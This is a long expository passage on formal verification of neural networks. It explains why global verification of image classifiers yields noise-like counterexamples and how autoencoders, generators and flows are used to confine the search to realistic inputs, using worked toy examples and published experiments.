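# Noise-like and realistic counterexamples in the global verification of neural networks

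## What does a neural network verifier check, and what is a counterexample?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a neural network meets a requirement on every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tries. It adapts methods that computer scientists developed to prove ordinary programs correct. A *verifier* is a program that attempts such a proof. If the network violates the requirement, the verifier may instead return an input on which it does so, called a *counterexample*.

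Engineers want counterexamples because a concrete failure gives them a place to start looking for a fault. For image classifiers, it is often unclear whether counterexamples help in this way, because a search over every possible image tends to find ones that look like noise. Several research groups have tried to restrict the search to inputs that resemble real data.

### Classifiers and properties

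A *classifier* is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits takes a list of pixel brightnesses, passes it through layers of arithmetic units called neurons, and outputs ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Many classifiers add a last step, softmax, which replaces each score zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)). The results are positive and sum to one, so users often read them as probabilities. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so a verifier that checks only the winning class can ignore it.

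Nobody can write down in mathematics which arrangements of pixels show a seven and which do not. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks of the similar task of telling dogs from cats that anyone able to do this would probably not need a neural network. Verification therefore deals in narrower requirements. A *property* consists of a *precondition*, which is a condition on the input, and a *postcondition*, which the output must meet whenever the input satisfies the precondition. For a network f, the verifier has to settle whether

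for all x: if pre(x), then post(f(x)).

A counterexample is an x for which pre(x) is true and post(f(x)) is false.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a much-studied network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. One of its properties has the precondition that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. A counterexample to this property is a short list of distances, speeds and angles, which an engineer who knows aircraft can judge by reading it. A counterexample for an image classifier is a list of hundreds of brightness values. A person can judge it only by looking at the picture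 the values form, and the definition of a counterexample does not require that picture to show anything recognisable.

### Constraint solving and abstract interpretation

Verifiers based on constraint solving search for a failure and treat its absence as proof that the property holds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this as solving a dual problem, which means determining whether some x exists that meets the precondition and violates the postcondition.

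The tool translates the network into a formula. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies an activation function, most often the *ReLU*, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum is already linear arithmetic, and the tool encodes the ReLU as a split between two cases, z ≤ 0 and z > 0. It combines the formulas for all the neurons with the precondition and the *negation* of the postcondition, and a solver searches for values that satisfy all of them at once. If such values exist, the values of the input variables are the counterexample. If none exist, the property holds.

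This procedure always reaches an answer in principle, but it can require too much computation to finish in practice. A network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons (Swisa and Katz, 2025, *Learning to Split*). Practical solvers depend on ruling out large groups of combinations early.

*Abstract interpretation* works with whole sets of inputs. In its simplest form, the tool starts with an interval for each input number, say 0.4 to 0.6 for every pixel, and computes layer by layer an interval for each neuron that is certain to contain every value the neuron can take. If all the outputs in the final intervals meet the postcondition, the property holds. However, the intervals are usually too wide because they drop the relations between neurons. When they include outputs that break the postcondition, the tool cannot determine whether a real input produces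 those outputs or the approximation introduced them. It then ends undecided, without a counterexample.

The two approaches now overlap. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation, a scheme called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, and where these are too loose, it splits the problem into parts and computes tighter bounds for each.

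### A network small enough to check by hand

Swisa and Katz give a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons whose output is

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let the precondition be that x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and let the postcondition be y > −0.5. A constraint solver negates the postcondition and searches this rectangle for a point with y ≤ −0.5. Splitting on the two ReLUs leaves three cases instead of four, because if x₁ is zero or negative then x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive, and both neurons output 0.

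| Case | Output y | Points with y ≤ −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | none |
| x₁ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | −2x₁ | those with x₁ ≥ 0.25 |
| x₁ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ | those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 |

The second case contains the point (0.3, 0.7). There the first neuron outputs 0.6, the second outputs 0, and y = −0.6, so the property fails and (0.3, 0.7) is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input, without trusting the solver. The organisers of the annual verifier competition check submitted counterexamples in the same way (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

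The point (0.3, 0.7) is only one of many counterexamples, which together fill more than a third of the rectangle. The formula does not distinguish typical inputs from unusual ones, so the solver may return any of these points. Which one it returns depends on the order in which it tries the cases and on its internal arithmetic.

Intervals give a different result on the same network. Over the rectangle, 2x₁ ranges from −2 to 2 and x₁ − x₂ from −2 to 1, so the two neurons output at most 2 and 1, and the tool computes that y lies between −2 and 1. Because that range includes values above and below −0.5, the tool stops undecided. It also fails to prove some true properties. For example, y ≤ 0.5 holds everywhere because the real maximum of y is 0, but the computed upper bound of 1 is too high to prove it. The bound is loose because it combines an output of 0 from the first neuron with an output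 of 1 from the second, which never occur for the same x₁. Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5. For x₁ between −1 and 0 the intervals give y = 0, for x₁ between 0 and 0.5 they give at most 0.5, and for x₁ between 0.5 and 1 they give at most 0.

A *falsifier* is a program that only searches for violations of a property. It does not try to cover all inputs, so failing to find a violation does not prove that the property holds. In their entry for *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer describe a falsifier called DNNF that rewrites a property as a set of robustness problems and then runs *adversarial attacks* on them. Adversarial attacks are algorithms, first built to fool classifiers, that typically change an input step by step in the direction that changes the output most.

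On the toy network, such an attack starting from (0.1, 0.7) finds y = −0.2. The slope there leads it to increase x₁, and one step takes it to (0.3, 0.7). If it starts from (−0.5, 0.5), both neurons are at 0 and the slope is zero in every direction, so it gets stuck, even though there are many counterexamples on the other side of the rectangle. Falsifiers can miss counterexamples in this way, but they are often fast and can handle networks that are too large for a proof.

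### Local and global properties

A *local property* has to hold only near a given data point. The standard example is robustness, which requires the network to give the same class to a correctly classified image c and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most some small ε. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. A counterexample to this property is a slightly altered copy of a real image, so a person can normally still see what it shows.

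A proof of a local property for one image covers only that image's neighbourhood. An engineer can repeat the proof for a thousand images, but Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) point out in *VeriFlow* that the result then depends on the quality of the data set, a limitation it shares with ordinary testing.

A *global property* must hold over the whole input space. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses fairness as an example: the network must give the same output for any two people whose descriptions differ only in a protected feature such as sex. A counterexample is a pair of such descriptions for which the network gives different outputs. If the network assesses loan applications, the pair might describe two four-year-olds with thirty years of employment who differ only in sex. This pair would be a valid counterexample because the property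 as written covers it.

Xie and colleagues also study a global property that requires a digit classifier's confidence to exceed a threshold whenever it assigns an image to a given digit. They measure confidence by how far the highest score is above the others. The precondition is "true", which every input satisfies, so the property covers photographs, blank squares and random speckle as well as handwriting. Any of these is a counterexample if the network assigns it to that digit without enough confidence.

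### Image sets and models of the data

Experiments in this area use a few standard collections of images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier for it has 784 inputs. FashionMNIST has the same size and format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories, which are harder to tell apart than digits. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains about 52,000 photographs of 43 types of road sign.

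Researchers treat each collection as a sample from a *data distribution*, the probability distribution that produces the network's real inputs. An *out-of-distribution* input is one that this distribution would practically never produce. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of handwritten digits, for example, so researchers approximate it with a second network trained on the sample. This second network, called a *distribution model*, usually belongs to one of four families.

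An *autoencoder* compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. It learns to do this only for data like its training data, so a large difference between the input and the rebuilt version suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, is an autoencoder whose training also pushes the codes towards a simple, known distribution, usually a bell-shaped one centred on zero. A user can therefore draw a code from that distribution and decode it into a new image.

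A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of a generator that turns random codes into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. Training sets the two against each other until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the generator's images from real ones. The generator can then produce new images without the discriminator.

A *flow* is a network that transforms a simple distribution into the data distribution through reversible steps. Because the transformation can run backwards, a flow can compute a probability density for any given image, which is why Abu Zaid and colleagues prefer flows to GANs and VAEs.

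VAEs, GANs and flows produce images from codes, and the space of those codes is the model's *latent space*. A code can have far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, except in a flow, which must have as many numbers as pixels because it is reversible.

### What debugging a network involves

Xie and colleagues write that meaningful counterexamples can greatly simplify debugging, but they do not say which part. Debugging a network begins with deciding whether a counterexample reveals a real fault. The verifier has shown that the input breaks the property as written, but an engineer still has to judge whether the network will ever receive such an input and whether the property is the right one to require. After seeing the two four-year-old loan applicants, a bank might tighten the precondition and leave the network unchanged.

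If the fault is real, the engineer has to find its cause. Unlike an ordinary program, a network has no faulty line of code to find, only weights, so the engineer usually looks for a problem in the training process, such as a kind of image missing from the data, wrong labels, or a step that distorts images before they reach the network. The engineer may then fix the fault by collecting more data and retraining, changing some weights directly, or adding a filter that rejects certain inputs.

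The next step is to check the repair, which takes more than rerunning the old counterexample. Suppose an engineer lowers the weight 2 to 0.4 in the toy network. The output at (0.3, 0.7) rises from −0.6 to −0.12, and y never falls below −0.4 anywhere in the rectangle, so the violated property y > −0.5 now holds. But the output at (1, 0) is now −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, which violates y ≤ 0.5, a property that the original network satisfied.

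## Why does a search over every possible input tend to end in noise?

When Xie and colleagues checked their confidence property over all possible images, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none that they saw looked close to the MNIST data. Five factors contribute to this, none of which is enough on its own: the form of the query, the size of the input space, the limits of training, the wording of the property and the search method.

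### The solver stops at the first violation

A single violating input settles a constraint solver's query, and a recognisable digit settles it no better than random speckle.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens inside such a solver. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it to verify convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier.

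Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and starts every variable in the query at 0. It then looks for a variable outside its permitted range, or a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and changes a value to fix the problem. This can cause another problem, which the solver fixes in a later step. If it has to fix the same ReLU too often, it splits the query into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. It stops as soon as every variable is within its range and every ReLU's output matches its input.

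Katz and colleagues work through an example using a tiny network with one input and two hidden ReLUs. The network's output always equals its input. They search for an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0, so the output is below its range. The solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of what the two ReLUs produce, so the solver raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
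3. This ReLU now has an output of 0.5 for an input of 0, which is impossible, so the solver raises its input to 0.5.
4. That value comes directly from the network's input, so the solver raises the network's input to 0.5 as well.
5. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should. Everything fits, and the solver returns 0.5.

Any input from 0.5 to 1 was a correct answer. The solver returned the lowest one because it raised the output only as far as the output's required range demanded. If all the network's real inputs lay near 0.8, the solver would still return 0.5, because the query contains no information about real inputs. The simplex method normally has a second phase that improves the solution according to a cost function, which could in principle favour realistic inputs. Katz and colleagues leave this phase out because a yes-or-no query doesn't need it.

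This explains why a verifier isn't biased towards natural images, but not why they are so rare in its output. If most violating inputs looked like digits, an unbiased solver would usually return one that did.

### Real images fill almost none of the input space

Most images of any kind do not look like digits. Take a picture of 28 by 28 pixels in which every pixel independently has a random brightness between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The brightness of one pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289. Averaging over 784 pixels divides the standard deviation by √784, which is 28. The average brightness of the whole picture therefore has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

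0.289 / 28 ≈ 0.0103.

MNIST images are mostly black background, and their average brightness is about 0.13. This is 0.37, or about 36 standard deviations, below the mean of the random pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent values, puts the probability that a random picture is this dark below 1 in 10⁹³.

Darkness is also one of the easier features of a digit image for a random image to match. Even a random image that was dark enough would almost certainly be speckle, because its pixels would vary independently of their neighbours, whereas a digit has connected strokes. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, accordingly call the data distribution an infinitesimal portion of the input space.

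Verifiers don't pick pictures at random, so the volume argument is not sufficient by itself. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, which makes an image completely black, and changes values only to fix violated constraints. A falsifier can start from a real photograph. A verifier checking a local property works with the same 784 pixels but stays so close to one real image that its counterexamples normally remain recognisable.

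The argument also concerns all images, while a verifier returns only those that violate the property. Suppose a classifier met the property on every noise image and violated it only on a few badly written sevens. Those sevens would occupy a tiny part of the input space, but a complete verifier would still have to return one of them. The large volume of noise images therefore matters only if the network also violates the property on many of them.

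### Training does not settle what happens away from the data

Toledo and colleagues describe a classifier as an approximation of a *partial function*, a function defined for only some inputs. For example, a digit classifier approximates the function from pictures of digits to the digits they show. This function has no value for an image of speckle. The trained network still computes ten scores for every possible image, but Toledo and colleagues argue that its behaviour on inputs outside the data distribution should count as undefined.

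Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They produced what they called *fooling images*, which a network assigns to a class with high confidence although people see nothing of that class in them. One of the networks they tested was an MNIST classifier with an error rate of 0.94 per cent.

Their search imitated evolution, starting with images of random pixels and changing some pixels at random. It kept a new image whenever the classifier gave it higher confidence for some digit than any earlier image. For all ten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like television static but that the classifier rated at 99.99 per cent confidence or more.

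Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the fault through training. They added an eleventh class for fooling images, put 6,000 of them into the training data, retrained the network and ran the search again. The search found new fooling images that the retrained network classified just as confidently. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, and the search still succeeded. The same remedy worked better for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One round of retraining reduced that network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent.

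Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. It divides the whole input space among them, so the region it assigns to the digit 7 may be far larger than the part that sevens occupy. The classifier can be highly confident that an image deep inside this region is a 7 even when the image is far from any real seven.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related result. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Beyond some point, αx stays in a single region, where the scores are

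f(αx) = αVx + a

for a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. If vₖ and vⱼ are the rows of V for classes k and j, then the lead of class k over class j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ).

For almost every x, one class has the largest value of v·x, and its lead over every other class grows without limit as α grows, so the probability softmax gives it approaches 1. With ten classes, a lead of 5 over each of the other nine gives a probability of 94 per cent, and a lead of 10 gives 99.96 per cent. The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

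The proof does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues tested the idea by experiment. They multiplied the pixel values of random images until an MNIST classifier was 99.9 per cent confident, which took a median factor of only 1.5. After they moved the values back into the permitted range, the classifier was still more than 95 per cent confident on 98.7 per cent of the images.

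Overconfidence on noise is common in ordinary classifiers but avoidable, and training can reduce it. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and searched near each one for the image on which the network was most confident. They then trained the network to have low confidence on that image too. On noise, the resulting MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Its error rate on real digits was 0.66 per cent, against 0.51 per cent with ordinary training. The theorem still applied to this classifier, but the median scaling factor rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵. Later, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changed the classifier itself by adding an extra class, and proved that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

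The networks in these experiments were too confident, whereas a network is not confident enough on the noise images that violate the confidence property. Both are possible because ordinary training doesn't fix the scores of noise images. The ordinary MNIST classifier of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.463 on noise. When they searched near those images, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, the average rose to 1.000.

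Abu Zaid and colleagues checked one property that required high confidence whenever the classifier chose a given digit, and another that required low confidence. Verification over all images found noise images as counterexamples to both. A network that behaves inconsistently on noise is likely to violate almost any demanding property on some noise image.

A classifier that violates a property on noise can also violate it on realistic images. When Xie and colleagues restricted the confidence property to images that an autoencoder could reconstruct well, the verifier still found counterexamples for their MNIST classifiers. Each of these also violates the unrestricted property, so the search over all images could have returned one of them.

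### Some properties are bound to fail

A network can violate a property on noise even when it responds to noise sensibly. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier to have low confidence on noise, and it gives all ten digits nearly equal scores on a noise image. One digit still scores slightly higher than the others, and the classifier violates the confidence property because the property requires that digit to lead by a large margin.

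Xie and colleagues and Abu Zaid and colleagues use the same formula for confidence. If the classifier chooses digit c, and y₀ to y₉ are the scores before softmax, then

conf = y_c − (1/10) × (sum of the other nine scores).

Xie and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 20. Abu Zaid and colleagues used 17 for the noise images they show for this property. The calculations below apply a threshold of 17 to four sets of scores.

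| Scores | conf | Softmax probability of the winner | Above 17? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for one digit, 1 for the other nine | 20 − 0.9 = 19.1 | over 99.9999% | yes |
| 3 for one digit, 1 for the other nine | 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 | 45% | no |
| 16 for one digit, 1 for the other nine | 16 − 0.9 = 15.1 | 99.9997% | no |
| 20 for two digits, 1 for the other eight | 20 − 2.8 = 17.2 | 50% | yes |

The formula depends mainly on the size of the top score, and less on how close the second digit's score is. An image with a top score of 16 violates the property even though softmax gives that digit a probability near 1, while an image for which the classifier gives two digits nearly equal scores satisfies it.

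Faint images tend to have small scores. In a ReLU network without *biases*, which are constants added to the weighted sums, multiplying every pixel by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number. Dimming an image to 89 per cent of its brightness would therefore lower a confidence of 19.1 to just below 17. Biases make this relation inexact. If an image is dimmed to complete black, all its pixels are 0, so its scores come from the biases alone, and some digit still gets the highest score. In a shapeless image, some pixels raise a digit's score and others lower it, so no score is likely to become very large.

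Raising the confidence threshold can only add counterexamples, because every image with a confidence of at most 1 also has a confidence of at most 15. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 1 to 15 could produce more atypical images even when they restricted the search to typical digits.

A similar weakness affects the 20 global properties that Toledo and colleagues tested on a classifier for FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. These properties concern the order of the classifier's scores. One of them requires that whenever the classifier labels an image "sneaker", it scores "sandal" above "shirt". This is reasonable for a picture of a shoe, but there is no reason to expect it for speckle that the classifier happens to label "sneaker".

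Strict global robustness fails for a more basic reason. It requires a classifier to assign the same class to any two images whose pixels each differ by at most ε, wherever those images lie in the input space. If a classifier assigns image a to one class and image b to another, we can blend a into b in equal steps, with no pixel changing by more than ε per step. For ε = 0.1, ten steps are always enough, because pixel values range from 0 to 1. The sequence begins in one class and ends in another, so at least one step changes the class, and the images before and after that step are a counterexample.

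Only a classifier that gives every image the same class can satisfy this property. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to an earlier definition, which inputs near a classification boundary cannot satisfy. Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how much the scores may change instead of requiring the class to stay the same.

The boundary between two classes has to lie somewhere, so a violation of strict robustness does not reveal a fault. The counterexample need not be noise. Blending a real 3 with a real 8 produces a counterexample in which both images look like a faded 3 and a faded 8 on top of each other. But the boundary also runs through the rest of the input space, and a verifier may return a pair from any part of it.

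### The search method changes the kind of noise

Toledo and colleagues ran four falsifiers based on adversarial attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD) and three verifiers (Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum) on their FashionMNIST properties. They printed the counterexamples that scored highest on a measure of similarity to the data. Even among these, the falsifiers' images looked like random noise. The verifiers' images contained larger blocks of similar pixels but still showed little recognisable pattern.

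The falsifiers' results fit the way gradient attacks work. FGSM computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker would bring the output closer to a violation, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. PGD repeats such steps. If the attack starts from random pixels, small steps leave most of the randomness in place. For example, two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.8 and 0.2 still differ by at least 0.4 after each has moved by 0.1. The attack stops once it finds a violation, even if the image is still noisy.

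PGD also found violations easily, succeeding in 85 of 100 runs with a median time of just over a second. A search that succeeds this quickly has little chance to move far from its starting point.

Verifiers that use linear programming tend instead to return an image at a corner of a region with flat sides. The violating images form such a region once the verifier has fixed which ReLUs are active, because the remaining conditions are then linear. In a space with n dimensions, at least n conditions must hold with no slack at a corner.

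Xie and colleagues used an MNIST classifier with 196 pixels and ten hidden neurons. If its outputs are linear, fixing each hidden ReLU as on or off adds ten conditions, requiring one digit to score highest adds nine, and the confidence threshold adds one. At a corner, 196 independent conditions hold exactly, and at most 20 of them can be from this list. The rest must come from the limits on pixel values, so at least 176 pixels are completely black or white.

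Real digits also consist largely of black and white pixels, so extreme values alone do not make an image unnatural. Whether it looks natural depends on how the pixels are arranged. At a corner, this arrangement depends on the network's weights, and nothing requires the white pixels to join into strokes. Corners may also help explain the blocks that Toledo and colleagues saw, since many pixels can end up at the same limit. Pixels that a solver leaves at their starting value would have a similar effect. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

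Nguyen and colleagues offer better evidence that the search method affects how the images look, because they tried three methods on the same ImageNet classifier. Changing pixels independently produced static. Evolving a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position produced regular images with repetition and symmetry. Following the gradient from the average ImageNet picture produced a third kind of image, also mostly unrecognisable. All three methods found images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

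The formula-based method is especially informative because it can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to evolve images by choosing the ones they liked, and some of the results looked like familiar objects to people and were classified as those objects. When Nguyen and colleagues selected images by the classifier's confidence instead, the method mostly produced patterns that people could not identify. Some of these contained a typical detail of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Selecting for a high classifier score was therefore not enough to make the method produce images of natural objects, even though it could.

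### Networks with readable counterexamples

Global verification does not always produce meaningless counterexamples. The aircraft network in Albarghouthi's example belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers first built the system as a table of more than two gigabytes that lists the recommended action for each situation, then trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds.

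Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that if the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict", the advice to carry on, must never be the worst-scoring option. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The engineers could interpret the result and judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may still favour turning even when the intruder is far away.

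Another property requires that, if the aircraft are far apart in altitude and the network has just advised a weak left turn, it either repeat that advice or report that the situation is clear. After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The network's output disagreed with the original table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it.

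Reluplex does not favour natural inputs here any more than it does with images, but any five values within the permitted ranges describe an encounter between two aircraft. The original table also gives an intended answer across the range of situations, so it is clear what the network should do over most of its input space.

The small number of inputs matters too. Suppose realistic values take up half of each input's range, independently of the other inputs. They then fill a quarter of the space for two inputs, 1/32 for five, and about one part in 10²³⁶ for 784.

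A readable counterexample can still be unrealistic, as the two four-year-old loan applicants were, but a reader notices the problem at once. If the network has only two inputs, an engineer can check for it without knowing the subject, by plotting the counterexample with the training data and seeing whether it falls among the data points or far from them.

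## How can a verifier be confined to realistic inputs?

An image of 784 pixels has too many dimensions to plot as a point among its training data, so researchers train a model of the data distribution and build it into the verifier's query. They have used an autoencoder within the property to filter images, a generator to supply the network's input, and a flow to mark out the densest part of the data distribution.

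The toy network from the first section can illustrate all three. Its output is y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the property requires y > −0.5 whenever x₁ is between −1 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the network's real inputs lie close to the line x₁ = x₂, mostly with values between 0 and 0.2. The counterexample (0.3, 0.7) is then unlike anything the network will receive.

### An autoencoder as a filter

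Xie and colleagues let a property refer to the output of a second network, which they call a specification network. In one of their examples, a car's controller must brake whenever a separately trained detector detects a stop sign in the camera image. The detector replaces a definition of stop signs in terms of pixels.

To restrict a property to realistic images, they use an autoencoder g as the specification network. If P is the original property and f the network to verify, the new property is

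for all x: if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε, then P(x, f(x)).

Here d is the largest difference at any single pixel. The new property requires only images that the autoencoder rebuilds to within ε at every pixel to satisfy P, so any counterexample to it also violates the original property.

For the toy network, let g average the two inputs and return the average twice. The distance between x and g(x) is then |x₁ − x₂|/2. With ε = 0.1, the filter rejects (0.3, 0.7), whose distance is 0.2. It accepts (0.5, 0.5), whose distance is 0, even though real inputs rarely exceed 0.2. The network outputs −1 there, so the property still fails. This autoencoder captures that the two inputs are nearly equal but misses how large they usually are. A small reconstruction error shows that an autoencoder can compress an input, but the data distribution may still be unlikely to produce that input.

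The solver receives both networks as one set of constraints. For the confidence property on MNIST, which Xie and colleagues shrank to 14 by 14 pixels, the set contains the following:

1. One variable for each of the 196 pixels. The two networks share these variables, so they always process the same image.
2. Two variables for each hidden neuron of either network, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, linked by the two cases of the ReLU.
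3. The filter, which requires xᵢ − g(x)ᵢ ≤ ε and g(x)ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel i. This adds 392 inequalities.
4. The negated postcondition, which requires digit c to score at least as high as each of the other nine digits and the confidence to be at most the threshold δ. This adds ten inequalities.

As with a single network, the property holds if these constraints have no solution. (The paper's theorem has "satisfiable" here, but its argument needs "unsatisfiable".) Every constraint except the ReLUs is linear. The distance d cannot be the ordinary Euclidean distance, because that would introduce squares, which a solver for linear arithmetic cannot process.

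Xie and colleagues extended Marabou, a solver that succeeded Reluplex, to read several networks, track which network each variable belongs to, and report counterexamples that involve more than one network. The core of the solver needed no substantial change because it works on constraints regardless of which network they came from. However, the filter enlarges the search. The classifier and the autoencoder each had ten hidden neurons, so the number of possible ReLU combinations rose from 2¹⁰, about a thousand, to 2²⁰, about a million.

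The user has to choose ε, and Xie and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.14. If ε is so small that no image passes the filter, the property holds trivially. A larger ε also admits noisy digits, because an image with speckle of up to about ε per pixel can pass if the autoencoder removes the speckle when it reconstructs the image.

### A generator in front of the network

With a filter, the solver still searches over all images. With a generator M, such as the decoder of a VAE, it can search over codes instead. Feeding the generator's output into the classifier f gives a single network f(M(z)), which maps a code z to the classifier's scores for the generated image.

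Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, proposed this composition as a way to define what it means for a classifier to be correct on all realistic images. They train a separate GAN for each digit, so the right answer is known without labels: the classifier should assign everything from the generator of eights to the class 8. If G_c is the generator for class c and z a random Gaussian code, they call a classifier C δ-correct when, for every class,

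probability that C(G_c(z)) = c is at least 1 − δ.

Their stronger condition, (ε, δ)-robustness, also covers the neighbours of each code. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over random codes z, the classifier assigns to c every image generated from a code within ε of z. Here ε limits the change in the code. A change within this limit usually produces a similar image, but it can change individual pixels by more than ε.

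The definition tolerates some errors because generators sometimes produce bad images. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. The group identified 96 correctly and either misread the other four or could not recognise them. A classifier that matches human perception would therefore match this generator's labels about 96 per cent of the time.

An engineer can estimate δ-correctness by sampling. About 10,000 random codes give the probability to within roughly one percentage point. Robustness also requires a verifier to check the neighbourhood of every sampled code, and each check took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes in 2019. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 checks would take about three and a half days for one classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta considered this infeasible for comparing many classifiers, so they searched for violations instead. For example, their attacks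 started from a code for an 8 and moved it in small steps that raised the classifier's score for 3.

Toledo and colleagues put a different question to the verifier. They ask whether the property holds for *every* code in a fixed region, so a single violating code is enough for a counterexample, however improbable that code is. Their method, DFV (distribution-based falsification and verification), takes a network f, a property, a trained generator M whose codes have d numbers, a radius c and any existing verifier or falsifier. It then proceeds as follows:

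1. It joins the generator and the network into f′(z) = f(M(z)).
2. It rewrites the property as a statement about codes: for all z in [−c, c]ᵈ, if pre(M(z)), then post(f′(z)).
3. It runs the verifier or falsifier on f′ and the rewritten property.
4. If the tool finds a violating code z*, DFV computes the image M(z*) and returns it as the counterexample. Otherwise it returns the tool's answer, "valid" or "unknown".

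Step 2 still applies the original precondition to the generated image, so the joined network has to output that image along with the scores. Toledo and colleagues used the precondition "true" in their experiments, so their network did not need to output the image.

In the toy example, let the code be a single number z, and let M(z) = (0.1 + 0.05z, 0.1 + 0.05z). For z ≥ −2 the joined network outputs −0.2 − 0.1z, which reaches −0.5 at z = 3. With c = 2 the verifier proves the property. With c = 5 it can return the counterexample z = 3, which decodes to (0.25, 0.25). The point (0.5, 0.5), which passed the autoencoder filter, would need z = 8, which is outside both ranges. The generator captures both the equality of the inputs and their usual size, but the verdict now depends on c.

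Toledo and colleagues note that a proof needs a model of the inputs that leaves out nothing realistic, whereas a counterexample is sure to be realistic only if the model admits nothing unrealistic. A learned generator guarantees neither. For example, a decoder with a two-number code produces only a two-dimensional sheet of images in a 784-dimensional space, and practically no real photograph lies exactly on that sheet. A proof about generated images extends to real ones only if the network treats a real image like the generated images near it.

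The generator must also be a network that the tool can process. Decoders for images often end in a sigmoid, a smooth curve that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1, and only one of the three verifiers that Toledo and colleagues tested supported it. They therefore replaced it with

ReLU(−ReLU(−0.25x + 0.5) + 1),

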